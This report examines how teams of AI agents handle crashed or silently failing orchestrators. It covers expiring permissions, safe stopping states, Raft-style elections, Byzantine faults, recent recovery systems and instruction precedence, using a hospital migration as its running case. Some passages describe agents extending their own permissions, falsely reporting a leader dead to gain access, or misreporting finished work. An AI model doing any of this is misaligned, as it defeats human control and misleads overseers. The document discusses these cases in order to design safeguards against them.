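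Under these rules, each worker can complete at most three batches after the last renewal, so the six of them can move at most 900 records. If permission lasted an hour and nothing else stopped them, they could move 54,000 records, nearly the whole job, with nobody in charge.

Shorter periods cause false alarms. If the network loses 1% of signals at random, a worker that stopped at the first missed signal would stop about 86 times a day. Waiting for three misses in a row cuts this to about once every four months for one worker, or once every three weeks for a team of six. False alarms are more common on real networks because a fault that drops one message often drops the next few too.

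People cannot renew a permission every 10 seconds, so permission from a human principal has to last longer. A manager who approves four hours of work at six in the evening and goes to bed leaves the team idle from ten until morning. Approving fourteen hours would avoid the gap, but if the manager then tried to call off the work and failed, the team could continue all night. The right length depends on how much damage the team could do before the permission expired, so a long permission may be sensible for copying and a very short one for deletion.

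This machinery handles an orchestrator that has crashed or is out of reach. It does much less about silent failure, because an orchestrator that is sending six workers in the wrong direction can still renew their permission on time. The AI Village agents that inflated a polite refusal into an endorsement would have passed any test of whether their controller was running. If only a person can renew the lease, after looking at some of the work, that person has a chance to catch such a mistake. A lease does not help when two principals disagree, however, because both can keep renewing.

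### Stopping on the road and in the air

Engineers of self-driving cars have had to define a safe state precisely. Standard J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3 the system may ask a person in the car to take over, but at Level 4 it has to reach the minimal risk condition without help. Depending on what has gone wrong, that might mean stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder or driving back to a depot. A stopped car still carries some risk, and the amount depends on where it stops.

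This is even clearer with fixed-wing drones, which cannot stop in midair. The operator has to decide before takeoff what the drone will do if the radio link fails. Typically, it flies to a holding point, circles for a set time in case the link comes back, and then flies to a landing site. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can broadcast the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. If the operator has filed the procedure with them, they also know where the drone will go.

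Agent teams rarely make clear what they will do when they stop. The people and programs that depend on a team need to know this, or they may mistake a half-finished result for a complete one.

### When the cars stopped in San Francisco

The main objection is that stopping can also cause harm, sometimes to people who had no say in the decision. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers were affected and that driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

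Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. That day the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A sudden spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion. Police were already directing traffic at some intersections, and the city's Department of Emergency Management was advising residents to stay home.

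Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a hypothetical example shows how a system that copes on other days can fail during a power cut. If 20 staff can each answer two requests a minute, they can handle 40 in total, well above the 10 that normally come in. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour it holds 600 requests, and a car that joins it waits 15 minutes at an intersection. Each request is reasonable on its own, but the staffing plan was based on cars needing help at different times, and a power cut makes many of them need it at once.

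Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The outage took down cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the remote staff may also have been harder to reach, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog alone. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company treats every car as independent.

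As the outage continued, Waymo stopped its cars a second time, more successfully. It paused the whole service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. During the first stop, each car had halted wherever it encountered uncertainty, but this time the company chose where the cars would park and in what order they would leave. Waymo says this kept them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

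Waymo's later changes mostly reduce the cars' need to ask humans for confirmation. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was now adjusting them to a larger fleet. An update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures, work with the mayor's office on preparedness, and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 had already taken. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should demand some sort of proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

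The power cut most weakens the argument's premise that a pause can usually be undone. Each car could drive on once it had its answer, but the drivers behind it had already lost time, and in an earthquake those drivers might include an ambulance crew. In the earlier formula, *c* and *w* both rise when many agents stop together, because the agents obstruct each other and compete for the attention of the same few people. Also, if a team halts whenever its controller's signal disappears, any outsider who can block the signal can halt the team.

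The case suggests that whoever designs a rule for stopping should work out what happens if every agent follows it in the same minute. It does not show that the cars should have proceeded despite their uncertainty. A car that guesses wrong at a dark intersection can kill someone, and Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how many needed a person's answer first.

### Choosing where to stop

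Defenders of stopping can fairly reply that the objection applies only to stopping all at once, at whatever point the work has reached. Designers can instead choose a safe state for each task, have the team reach it in stages, and allow a short list of actions that only preserve the current state.

Where an agent can safely stop depends on its task. An agent drafting a report can stop at any word, but one rotating passwords across a company's servers should not stop when only half of them have new passwords, because the servers may be unable to connect to each other. The designer has to find the points where an interruption does little harm and break the work into steps short enough that the agent can always reach one soon.

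In a staged stop, the team first stops taking on new work, then finishes or reverses the work in progress, and then saves its records. Workers that others depend on stop last. The team also sends a person one question on behalf of all its workers. If Waymo's cars had been able to ask one question about the power cut instead of one at each intersection where they were unsure, the queue might never have formed.

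The list of permitted preserving actions needs the most care, because an agent trying to finish its task can describe almost anything as preservation. Keeping a backup running or leaving a notice for users would qualify. An agent that extends its own permission "to keep things stable" is doing what the expiry is meant to prevent. People should write the list, keep it short and exclude anything that gives the agents more access or more time.

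The six workers in the hospital stop at the obvious point, which is the wrong one because both systems are closed. They stop cleanly within a minute of the crash and the records are safe, but a hospital that normally takes 120 bookings an hour could lose well over a thousand by morning.

A better plan would have named a different safe state before the move began, with the old system open again. This is possible only if the workers copy records and leave the originals alone. While they wait, the workers may keep the backups running, let clinic staff look up appointments without changing them, and post a notice with a telephone number. They may not reopen the old system without approval, because that changes what patients can do, and any booking that patients alter there will no longer match its copy in the new system. The hospital would therefore have to approve reopening as the safe state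 in advance, with a time limit. If nobody answered within 30 minutes, the workers would reopen the old system, record every change from then on and keep the new one closed. The delay would then mean about 60 lost bookings and some repeated copying. The workers would also need permission for this one step that remains valid after the orchestrator fails, which the hospital could grant at the start.

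The conflict between the manager and the supplier is harder to handle. The manager wants the old system back, which happens to match the fallback, while the supplier wants the move completed. The workers shouldn't let the 30 minutes run out and treat the result as settled, because the hospital approved that step for a case in which nobody answers, and here two people have answered. Unless the hospital has already decided whose instructions take priority, this approach only allows the workers to pause, tell both people that their instructions conflict, and wait while more bookings are lost.

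## The case for fixing succession and precedence in advance

The hospital could have avoided the deadlock between its manager and the software supplier by writing down, before the move began, whose instructions prevail. Before any team of agents starts work, people can set a succession rule for the coordination role and an order of precedence for conflicting instructions.

### The argument

Some orchestrators will crash, though nobody can predict when. Networks also lose connections, people go to sleep, and two managers of one project sometimes want different things. Because these kinds of failure are familiar, the people in charge can decide what should happen while they still have the time and authority to do so. After a failure they may be out of reach, and the agents cannot make the decision for them.

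A rule fixed in advance also works when agents cannot reach each other to negotiate a new arrangement. If a network fault cuts a team in two, each half can work out from the same rule whether it may continue.

Engineers can also test a succession rule by shutting down the orchestrator during a run on dummy data and checking whether the right worker takes over. Unlike a general order to stop, a succession rule keeps the work going when delay would hurt someone. But somebody has to foresee the case and choose the rule well, because agents may apply a bad rule just as promptly.

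### How five agents replace a leader

Computer scientists solved a version of the succession problem long before teams of AI agents existed. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a procedure that keeps records identical across a group of servers even if some of them crash. Ongaro and Ousterhout wanted Raft to be easy to understand. Of 43 students who learned both Raft and Paxos, the older standard, 33 did better on questions about Raft.

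Suppose five agents, A to E, use Raft. The software around each agent runs the procedure, so no language model has to reason about it. Raft divides time into numbered terms with at most one leader each, and A leads in term 4. A sends the others a regular signal, and each restarts a timer whenever the signal arrives.

1. A crashes and the signals stop.
2. C's timer runs out first. C moves to term 5, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
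3. Each agent has one vote per term and gives it to the first candidate that asks, unless its own record of the work is more up to date than the candidate's.
4. D and E vote for C, which now has three votes out of five. C becomes leader and starts sending signals, which keeps the others from holding elections of their own.

If two timers run out at almost the same moment, the four surviving agents may split their votes two to two. Term 5 then ends without a leader, and the agents try again after new random delays. The delays are random so that one agent usually asks for votes well before the rest. Ongaro and Ousterhout suggest delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds for servers. A team of agents could tolerate delays of several seconds.

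To win, a candidate needs votes from a majority of the full team, and crashed members still count toward the team's size. In a team of five, any two groups of three share at least one member, and each member has only one vote per term, so two candidates can never both win the same term. The team can lose two members and still elect a leader.

The check in step 3 protects finished work. A leader treats an entry in the record as final, or "committed", only once a majority of the team has stored it. Any majority that elects a new leader therefore includes at least one agent with that entry, and this agent will refuse to vote for a candidate that lacks it. C can win only if its record contains everything the team had committed under A.

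C is not designated beforehand in this procedure. Ongaro and Ousterhout first tried a fixed ranking of the servers, which is closer to a royal line of succession, but abandoned it. A lower-ranked server sometimes had to take over when a higher-ranked one failed, but doing so too soon could undo progress toward electing a leader. Every adjustment they made produced new special cases. Their experience suggests deciding in advance how to choose a successor, without naming one.

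### When the team splits in two

Now suppose that A does not crash. A network fault cuts A and B off from C, D and E.

On the larger side, C wins an election for term 5. A does not learn of this and keeps leading B in term 4. But A can store new entries only on itself and B, which are too few agents to commit anything. If B carries out only committed orders, it does nothing until the connection returns. A then sends D an order marked term 4. D has already seen term 5, so it refuses the order and replies with the higher number. A steps down, and C replaces the uncommitted entries that A and B had recorded.

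If a team of five split into groups of two, two and one, no group would have a majority and the whole team would halt. Raft allows a team to have no leader in order to avoid having two, so its design still reflects the case for stopping.

Raft keeps records consistent, but agents also act on the world. If B had sent 500 emails on A's order before it was committed, editing the log would not undo that. Agents therefore need to wait until an order is committed before taking any outside action on it. The databases and mail servers they use should also record the highest term number they have received and refuse requests with a lower one, just as they can refuse an agent whose permission has expired.

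### When agents may be wrong about what they report

Ongaro and Ousterhout assume that servers fail by stopping. This assumption is less realistic for a language model, which can report finishing a task it never began. An agent might also tell one colleague that the orchestrator is down and another that it is fine. This affects the rest of the team in much the same way whether the agent is lying or mistaken.

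*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analyzes this kind of fault through a story. Several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger on a common plan, but some may be traitors. The paper proves that if the generals can send only oral messages, agreement is possible only when more than two thirds of them are loyal.

Teaching slides from Imperial College London show why three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. A commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander is a traitor who gave the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. He ought to attack in the first case, but in the second, attacking would put him at odds with Lieutenant 2, who is loyal. No rule based on the messages is therefore right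 in both cases.

The general requirement for *f* faulty agents is a team of *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. One way to see why is to count replies. Up to *f* faulty agents may never answer, so the team has to be able to decide after *n* − *f* replies. But the missing answers may come from honest agents with slow connections, in which case all *f* faulty agents are among those that replied. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if

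(*n* − *f*) − *f* > *f*, which means *n* > 3*f*.

If two of a team's seven agents are faulty, the team decides based on five replies, at least three of which are honest. With six agents, it would have only four replies, and the two faulty agents could tie the vote.

| Faulty agents the team must tolerate | Team size if they only stop | Team size if they may report falsely |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
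| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

Digital signatures prevent some lies. If the commander signs an order, Lieutenant 2 can no longer misquote it. But signatures prove only who sent a message, so an agent can still sign a false report.

### Five copies of one opinion

The numbers in this table assume that each agent fails separately. Suppose that five agents vote on whether an orchestrator's new plan is sound, and that each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are, which has a probability of

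10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong exactly as often as any one of them, which is 10% of the time, and the four extra voters have added nothing.

Real teams are probably somewhere in between. If the agents all give the same answer in half of cases and vote independently in the other half, the majority is wrong about 5.4% of the time. Two more voters would cut a fully independent team's error rate to 0.3%, but the mixed team's only to 5.1%.

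Many teams consist of copies of one model. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature for developers, all subagents share one model and one set of tools. Copies can still behave differently, because a model's answers are partly random and each copy sees different material. But an ambiguous instruction that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others in the same way, and a team of seven designed to tolerate two faulty agents is not protected when all seven are misled at once.

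How much it matters that the voters are copies of one model depends on what they are voting about. Copies do no harm in a Raft election, which requires no judgment because ordinary software can check whether the timer has run out and compare two logs. A vote on whether the orchestrator has gone wrong does require judgment, so it needs voters built on different models or, better, a check that does not depend on opinion, such as counting the records in both of the hospital's systems.

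### How 2026 systems replace a failed agent

*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) deals mainly with agents that crash. Its system connects many agents, which can belong to different owners, and forms a small team for each task. Every agent regularly pings another. If it gets no answer, it asks several others to try, in case the fault lies in its own connection, and it declares the agent dead only if they all fail. Detecting a crash takes on average about 1.6 times the interval between checks, or roughly 16 seconds if agents check every 10 seconds. An agent that learns it was removed by mistake announces that it is still running.

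An orchestrator in PANDA can save its plan, the results so far and a list of the subtasks in progress to one or more peers. A peer that holds this copy monitors the orchestrator. If the orchestrator crashes, the peer appoints a replacement without an election, and the replacement resumes from the saved point. PANDA can also arrange agents in a chain, where each passes its work to the next. If an agent in the chain seems to have crashed, the one before it reissues the work with a higher "generation number", which serves the same purpose as a term in Raft, and agents further down drop any older version.

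In the main test of these methods, teams with ten workers, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, answered questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages, and at least one agent crashed during every task. PANDA completed 100% of the tasks and three earlier systems completed none. With an orchestrator at the center, PANDA's answers scored 72.3 out of 100 for overlap with the correct wording, against 74.1 without crashes. The earlier systems were rather easy to beat, because they could not recover from a crash and any answer counted as completion. Laws and Nita-Rotaru give no separate result for tasks on which the orchestrator crashed, so their figures are good evidence that a team can replace workers but weaker evidence about succession.

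Pinging cannot expose an agent that answers promptly but does poor work. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, call this a gray failure, and detect it through peer review. Another agent with the same ability scores each piece of work from 0 to 1 before the team uses it. Low scores go to a committee of two, which can replace the work. The scores also accumulate. For each agent the software averages the last eight shortfalls, meaning the gaps between its scores and those of healthy neighbors on the same kind of task. It then calculates

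*z* = (*x* − *m*) / max(*m* − *p*, 0.10),

where *x* is the agent's average shortfall, *m* is the median for its healthy neighbors and *p* is their 25th percentile. The denominator measures how much healthy agents normally vary. At a *z* of 1.2 or more the agent goes on a watch list, and after two readings in a row of 2 or more it gets no further ordinary work. If healthy neighbors have a median shortfall of zero and vary little, an agent with an average shortfall of 0.15 has a *z* of 1.5 and is only on watch, while a shortfall of 0.40 gives a *z* of 4. The team gives an excluded agent an occasional test task so that it can return once it has recovered.

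Chen and colleagues degraded two agents in a team of six by replacing their model with a far smaller one. MeshHeal answered 83.9% of problems correctly, against 80.7% for the best alternative, and used less than half as much text. In a separate series of mathematics problems, MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to exclude one degraded agent and 12 to exclude the other, with a range from 2 to 22.

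The most informative result for orchestrators comes from AutoGen, one of the rival systems, which Chen and colleagues set up with a manager that took part in every task. In the mathematics series, AutoGen's accuracy was 62.7% when all agents were healthy, 65.9% when only an ordinary worker was degraded, and 13.5% when only the manager was degraded. The manager kept responding throughout, so its failure was silent, and the team had no way to replace it. MeshHeal, which has no manager, scored 84.1% at that stage.

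MeshHeal's formula can miss a flaw that an agent shares with all its neighbors, because it measures the agent against them. Their scores drop together, so the shortfalls between them stay near zero, and so does *z*. In the experiments, the healthy reviewers ran on a much stronger model than the agents they were meant to catch.

MeshHeal routes work around a bad agent, while *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) replaces it. A language model first describes every role and decides which agents will review which others, and by what criteria. Each agent's messages all pass through a proxy, a small program that supervises the agent. If an agent misses a time limit or keeps failing its reviews, a separate "meta-agent" starts a new one in the same role with improved instructions.

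In a test of building desktop programs, MA-Mesh succeeded 75.3% of the time normally and 71.1% when agents shut down at random. The main rival designed to handle faults fell from 68.1% to 4.5%. Lee and colleagues also removed parts of their system while it built web applications under several kinds of fault at once.

| Version of MA-Mesh | Success rate |
| :- | :- |
| Complete | 49.8% |
| Without peer review | 17.6% |
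| Without replacement of agents | 4.1% |
| Without either | 0% |

Detecting a fault seems to achieve little if nothing then replaces the failed agent. But Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail, leaving their reliability to the underlying infrastructure. This moves the succession problem from the team to the component that repairs it. The problem may be easier to solve there, because an operator could run several copies of the meta-agent and let them elect a leader, as servers do in Raft.

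### How emergency services hand over command

Fire departments, police and medical services in the United States settle many of these matters in advance through the Incident Command System. California's fire agencies developed it in the 1970s, after several departments fought the wildfires of 1970 with different terminology, radios and chains of command.

The first qualified person at the scene takes command, and a more senior officer who arrives later does not automatically take over. To transfer command, the outgoing commander briefs the new one, face to face if possible, on the situation, the objectives and the people and equipment at work. Everyone then hears who is in command and from what time. The briefing serves the same purpose as Raft's check of the log. The announced time serves the same purpose as Raft's term number, because people know when the old commander's orders stop counting.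 When an outside team takes over a large fire, the responsible local official usually grants its commander authority separately, by signing a written delegation that sets out what the commander may do.

Each person reports to only one supervisor, and each supervisor should have a manageable "span of control", traditionally three to seven people and ideally five. If a supervisor with a crew of five is hurt and a neighboring supervisor who already has five people takes over that crew, the neighbor now has ten people to direct. A plan therefore needs a replacement for every supervisor as well as for the commander. Nobody has established the right number for an AI orchestrator, but the same arithmetic applies to a hierarchy of agents that loses a middle layer.

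Several agencies may share legal responsibility for an emergency, as the fire department and the Coast Guard might if a tanker burns in a harbor. Under "unified command", their commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan, and a single operations chief directs the crews. Each agency keeps its own authority. There is no tie-breaker if the commanders cannot agree, but their disagreement stays among themselves, so crews do not receive conflicting orders.

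People do not always follow these rules. In the radio transcripts from September 11, three quarters of the people with a formal coordinating role did not become coordinators, and fire crews also depart from the formal structure in practice.

### Whose instruction wins

AI companies have written orders of precedence for their models. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every instruction has a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

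| Level | Where the instruction comes from |
| :- | :- |
| Root | OpenAI; nobody can override it |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary it between products and kinds of user |
| Developer | The company that builds a product on the model |
| User | The person using the product |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages |

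The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then drops any that conflict with higher-level instructions, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the August 2026 changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not concern this order, and the October 2026 version still sorts rules into levels such as root and user.

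For a team of agents, the bottom row matters most. A message from another agent that reaches a worker as a tool result has no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some. OpenAI also specifies that the surrounding application, not the model, labels each message with its source. An orchestrator's orders therefore bind a worker only if the software delivers them as developer or user messages, or if such a message tells the worker to follow them. After an election, the software has to give the new leader's orders authority in one of these ways, or the workers would be right to treat them as information rather than instructions.

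Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar but looser ranking: Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users. Anthropic does not treat this as a strict hierarchy, because users have some protections that operators cannot remove. When two instructions from an operator conflict and one is more cautious, Claude should lean toward the cautious one.

Anthropic is more explicit than OpenAI's 2025 text about agents that direct other agents. When Claude orchestrates subagents, it acts as their operator or user, so they may take instructions from it, but it treats what they send back only as information. If an agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody gave the approval. Passing an approval down a chain cannot expand what it authorizes. Under such a rule, a newly elected leader could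 not create permission just by repeating that a manager had approved something.

Both companies rank principals by kind, which gives an odd result in the hospital. The supplier's staff set up the migration, so they probably wrote the developer's instructions, while the hospital manager is only a user. Under OpenAI's ranking, the supplier's instructions would take precedence, although the records and the patients are the hospital's. If the software treated both as users, the later message would replace the earlier one, and the two could keep overriding each other all night. OpenAI's ranking allows a better arrangement, but the developer has to write it. Anthropic likewise lets an operator give one user authority over, for example, a project's design and another authority over its budget. In either case, someone has to specify the arrangement before the conflict begins.

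### What an election cannot do

An election can fill the coordination role, but even a unanimous vote cannot create authority. The hospital can instead attach permissions to the role for its holder to use during a valid term. The authority then comes from the hospital, and the election only determines which agent may use it.

If permissions pass automatically to a new leader, agents and outsiders have a reason to trigger elections. An agent seeking wider access could falsely report that its orchestrator is dead, and an attacker who has taken over one worker could try to cut off the leader. It is therefore safer to give a successor fewer permissions than its predecessor had. For example, the winner of an election can inherit permission to copy another batch, but deletion should wait for a person.

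Silent failure is the more serious problem. Suppose the hospital's orchestrator has misread the time zone and is moving every appointment one hour early. Its signals arrive on time, so no timer runs out and no worker calls an election. Peer review might help, but MeshHeal took 8 to 12 tasks to work in the mathematics series. At that pace, workers handling batches of 50 would wrongly change about 400 to 600 records first. Reviewers given the same faulty instruction would also judge every record correct.

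In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) describe an orchestrator that runs a separate check on its results after a repair. In a controlled test, this check removed all the silent failures, meaning wrong but plausible answers that nobody had flagged. For such a check to work, somebody has to know what a right answer looks like. In the hospital, a program could compare a sample of moved appointments with the reminders that patients have already received.

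The same work bears on whether a list of rules can cover enough failures. Babu and Agrawal limit their system to known classes of failure, each with suitable repairs and a limit on attempts. For example, the system tries again after a timeout and runs a new search when information is outdated. It succeeded on 98.8% of 100 test tasks with injected faults, against 94.5% for simply trying again and 93.8% for replanning the whole task. When each method was allowed only one repair, the gap widened to 94.0% against 85.3% and 88.2%. Matching the repair to the fault therefore helps when the fault is on the list. But the test cannot show how often real failures fall outside the list, because the experimenters chose which faults to inject. In the comparison of MAST with developers' reports on GitHub, most of the reported failures fell outside MAST's list.

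Advocates of fixed rules can answer that a list of rules needs a final entry for any case the others don't cover. The repairs permitted in Babu and Agrawal's system include handing the problem to someone else and ending the task. A team whose last rule is to stop in a safe state and ask a person has an instruction for every case, though in unforeseen cases advocates of stopping would give the same instruction.

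### The hospital with rules in place

Before moving any records, the hospital could agree on a short set of rules with its supplier.

| Event | Rule |
| :- | :- |
| The orchestrator misses three signals | The workers hold an election, and four votes out of seven win |
| A worker wins | It may assign the remaining batches and renew the others' permission for up to an hour, but it may not delete records or open the new system |
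| People disagree about whether patients can book | The hospital's duty manager decides |
| People disagree about how to copy the records | The supplier decides |
| Anything else happens | The workers stop in the safe state and ask the duty manager |

The team has seven members because the orchestrator counts even after it has crashed. That allows for two more crashes among the six workers.

The workers notice the third missed signal after 30 seconds, when they would stop taking new batches anyway. They hold the election, and the winner renews their permission before it expires at 60 seconds. If the winner only coordinates and the other five each copy 50 records every 20 seconds, they move the remaining 20,000 in about 27 minutes. The move is then complete, and the hospital has lost just over 50 bookings, slightly fewer than if the workers had waited half an hour and reopened the old system.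 The new leader then asks the duty manager to open the new system. If the manager does not answer in time, the 30-minute fallback still applies.

The conflicting instructions are also easier to resolve now. If the manager on duty wants the old system back and the supplier wants to finish, the manager decides, because the dispute is about whether patients can book. The workers reopen the old system and tell the supplier why.

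But suppose the supplier wanted to finish because the old system's disks had begun to fail that evening. The supplier's instruction still has lower precedence, but the warning about the disks is still useful, and the workers should pass it to the manager before they do anything else. If the manager has already gone offline, the rules require them to put the hospital's bookings back on a failing machine. The final entry in the table does not help, because it applies only when no other rule does, and here another rule applies.

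## The case for improvising within limits

The hospital's rules send its bookings back to a failing machine because nobody knew about the disks when the hospital and its supplier agreed on the rules. They could add a rule about disks, but the next surprise would probably come from somewhere else. Planners have to guess what will matter. The workers carrying out a plan may know something the planners did not, but they can use that knowledge only if they are sometimes allowed to act on it.

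Most of the evidence that a team can improvise successfully within limits set by its principals comes from studies of people. Some of this research began as criticism of the idea that disasters need a firm chain of command.

### The dispute over command and control

*La Planificación de Emergencias en Comunidades* (Dynes, 1997), a Spanish translation of a 1994 article, traces that idea in the United States to the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950. Congress passed the act mainly to prepare for an enemy attack. Towns did not know what kind of emergency plan they needed, and since the armed forces had recently demobilized, former officers seemed the obvious people to write one. Later, local governments often gave the job to police and fire departments, which also had ranks and orders. Planners then applied the same model to nuclear plants and toxic cargo.

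Dynes sums up the model as chaos, command and control. It assumes that disasters make people panic and institutions break down, so somebody has to take command and restore control. Field research had already shown that most people do not behave this way, and Dynes argues that the false assumption leads to bad plans. Planners draw up detailed chains of command, put more effort into issuing orders than into finding out what is happening, and treat unplanned help as a disturbance. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, people who left after the governor's confusing evacuation order counted as evacuees, while those who had left earlier were considered weak-willed.

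Another assumption of the model is that an emergency is as easy to recognize as an air raid. Dynes points out that many emergencies develop slowly and that people tend to explain away the early signs. Even with a gauge, someone has to compare the reading with past conditions and decide that something is wrong. Teams of agents have the same difficulty recognizing silent failures.

Dynes proposes replacing the three Cs with continuity, coordination and cooperation. Continuity means building on what people and organizations already do every day instead of inventing a special structure for emergencies. Coordination suits a country where local, state and federal governments share authority and none can simply command the others. Cooperation means treating the public as a resource.

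*Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994) offers another argument against relying on routine rules, which is that disasters differ from everyday emergencies in kind as well as size. At a fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990, researchers counted 346 organizations on the scene, far more than any ordinary fire would bring together. Following a good everyday rule can also make things worse even when the rule applies, as in the hospital's migration. Fire crews normally respond as fast as they can, but rushing at an unidentified chemical can turn a small accident into a large one. Ambulance crews who hurry every patient to hospital can overwhelm the emergency room.

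Defenders of command structures draw a different lesson from the confusion of real disasters. Fire Engineering's *Battle-Proven Military Principles for Disaster Leadership* uses Hurricane Katrina to argue that each person must report to exactly one superior, because otherwise responders waste resources. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that the system lost important management functions as officials simplified it and extended it from wildfires to every hazard and every kind of responder. On this view, recent failures are evidence against only the simplified version.

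Moynihan, in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, observes that the system seemingly failed in Katrina, yet none of the official reviewers questioned whether it was basically sound. They may have judged that it was, or they may never have seriously considered an alternative.

*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, by Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, provides the most useful evidence on this dispute. It examines nine disasters in which federal search and rescue teams took part. Incident command worked best when the people using it already formed a community, the demands were routine for them, and few new groups or customs were emerging. Buck and colleagues call it a partial solution and doubt it can be a universal one. Their result fits Dynes's emphasis on continuity, since command seems to depend on ties that it does not create. But it also limits Dynes's argument.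 The research shows that people can behave well without a commander, though not that they can do a large, dangerous job without one.

### How a fire department changes its structure

In 2001, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts published a study of how a fire department's incident command system, though bureaucratic, could adapt so well to fires that changed from minute to minute. Part of their explanation is that firefighters keep rebuilding the command structure in four ways.

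- They build it up as needed. The first captain to arrive may command a single crew, and adds supervisors and specialists only as the work grows.
- They switch roles. An officer supervising one side of a building might take charge of the water supply once that side is safe.
- They let decisions move to whoever has the knowledge. At a chemical spill, a junior firefighter who knows the substance may in effect direct the work.
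- They reset. If the approach is failing, the commander can pull everyone back, take stock and organize the response again from the start.

Bigley and Roberts call the third of these "authority migrating", but the senior officer remains formally responsible for the result and can overrule the specialist. For agents, the equivalent would be to let the worker that best understands the old booking system decide how the others copy its records, using only the permissions the hospital has granted for the job.

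The department also lets firefighters improvise. They may use a tool for something it was not made for, or depart from a standard procedure, as long as they serve the commander's objectives and do not endanger other crews. They disapprove of acting entirely on one's own, which they call "freelancing". Improvisation depends on a shared and current picture of the fire, because a firefighter who does not know where the other crews are cannot tell whether improvising will endanger them.

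The study covers one department and doesn't compare it with a more rigid one, so it shows that a hierarchy can be flexible but not how flexibility affects firefighting results. The Dutch study *Situational incident command in the fire service* tests its theory in comparative simulations. It proposes adjusting the usual form of command and adding tools that make the system more forgiving of human mistakes.

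### What happened at Mann Gulch

On August 5, 1949, a crew of 16 was hiking down Mann Gulch, a steep valley in Montana, to fight what looked like an ordinary fire, which they expected to have surrounded by ten the next morning. Then the foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that the fire had cut off their route to the river. He turned the crew around and later told them to drop their tools. With the flames gaining on them, he lit a second fire in the grass ahead and called the others to lie down with him in its ashes, where nothing was left to burn. Nobody joined him. Dodge survived, and so did Sallee and Rumsey, who reached the ridge together. The other thirteen died.

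Weick's (1993) *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* is the best-known analysis. The crew members hardly knew each other, and little besides their roles held them together. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same title, those roles broke down twice. Dodge first sent the crew ahead under the second in command, which left nobody at the rear to repeat orders. The order to drop their tools then took away what made them firefighters. By the time Dodge called them into the ashes, they no longer saw him as a foreman giving an order, and one of them thought he had "gone nuts".

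A simpler explanation is that a man who lights a fire in front of people fleeing another fire will look mad however well organized they are. Weick also cites evidence that people under pressure fall back on their most practiced responses, which could explain why the crew ran even if their roles had not collapsed. One disaster, reconstructed years later, is too little evidence to decide between these explanations, but in each of them the crew had a solution available and could not recognize it.

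Weick suggests four things that would make a group less vulnerable, one of which is skill in improvising with whatever is at hand. Dodge's escape fire was a new idea to him, but he knew that fire needs fuel, and the Forest Service had taught its crews to start a backfire if they could and to choose for themselves where a fire would hit them. The escape fire roughly followed both guidelines. An agent would similarly need to know the purpose of its rules to find another way to achieve that purpose.

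Weick describes a "virtual role system," in which each member can imagine everyone else's role well enough to take it over. This should be easier for agents than for a firefighting crew, because each worker agent can have a copy of the orchestrator's plan, along with the reasons for it and the limits on it.

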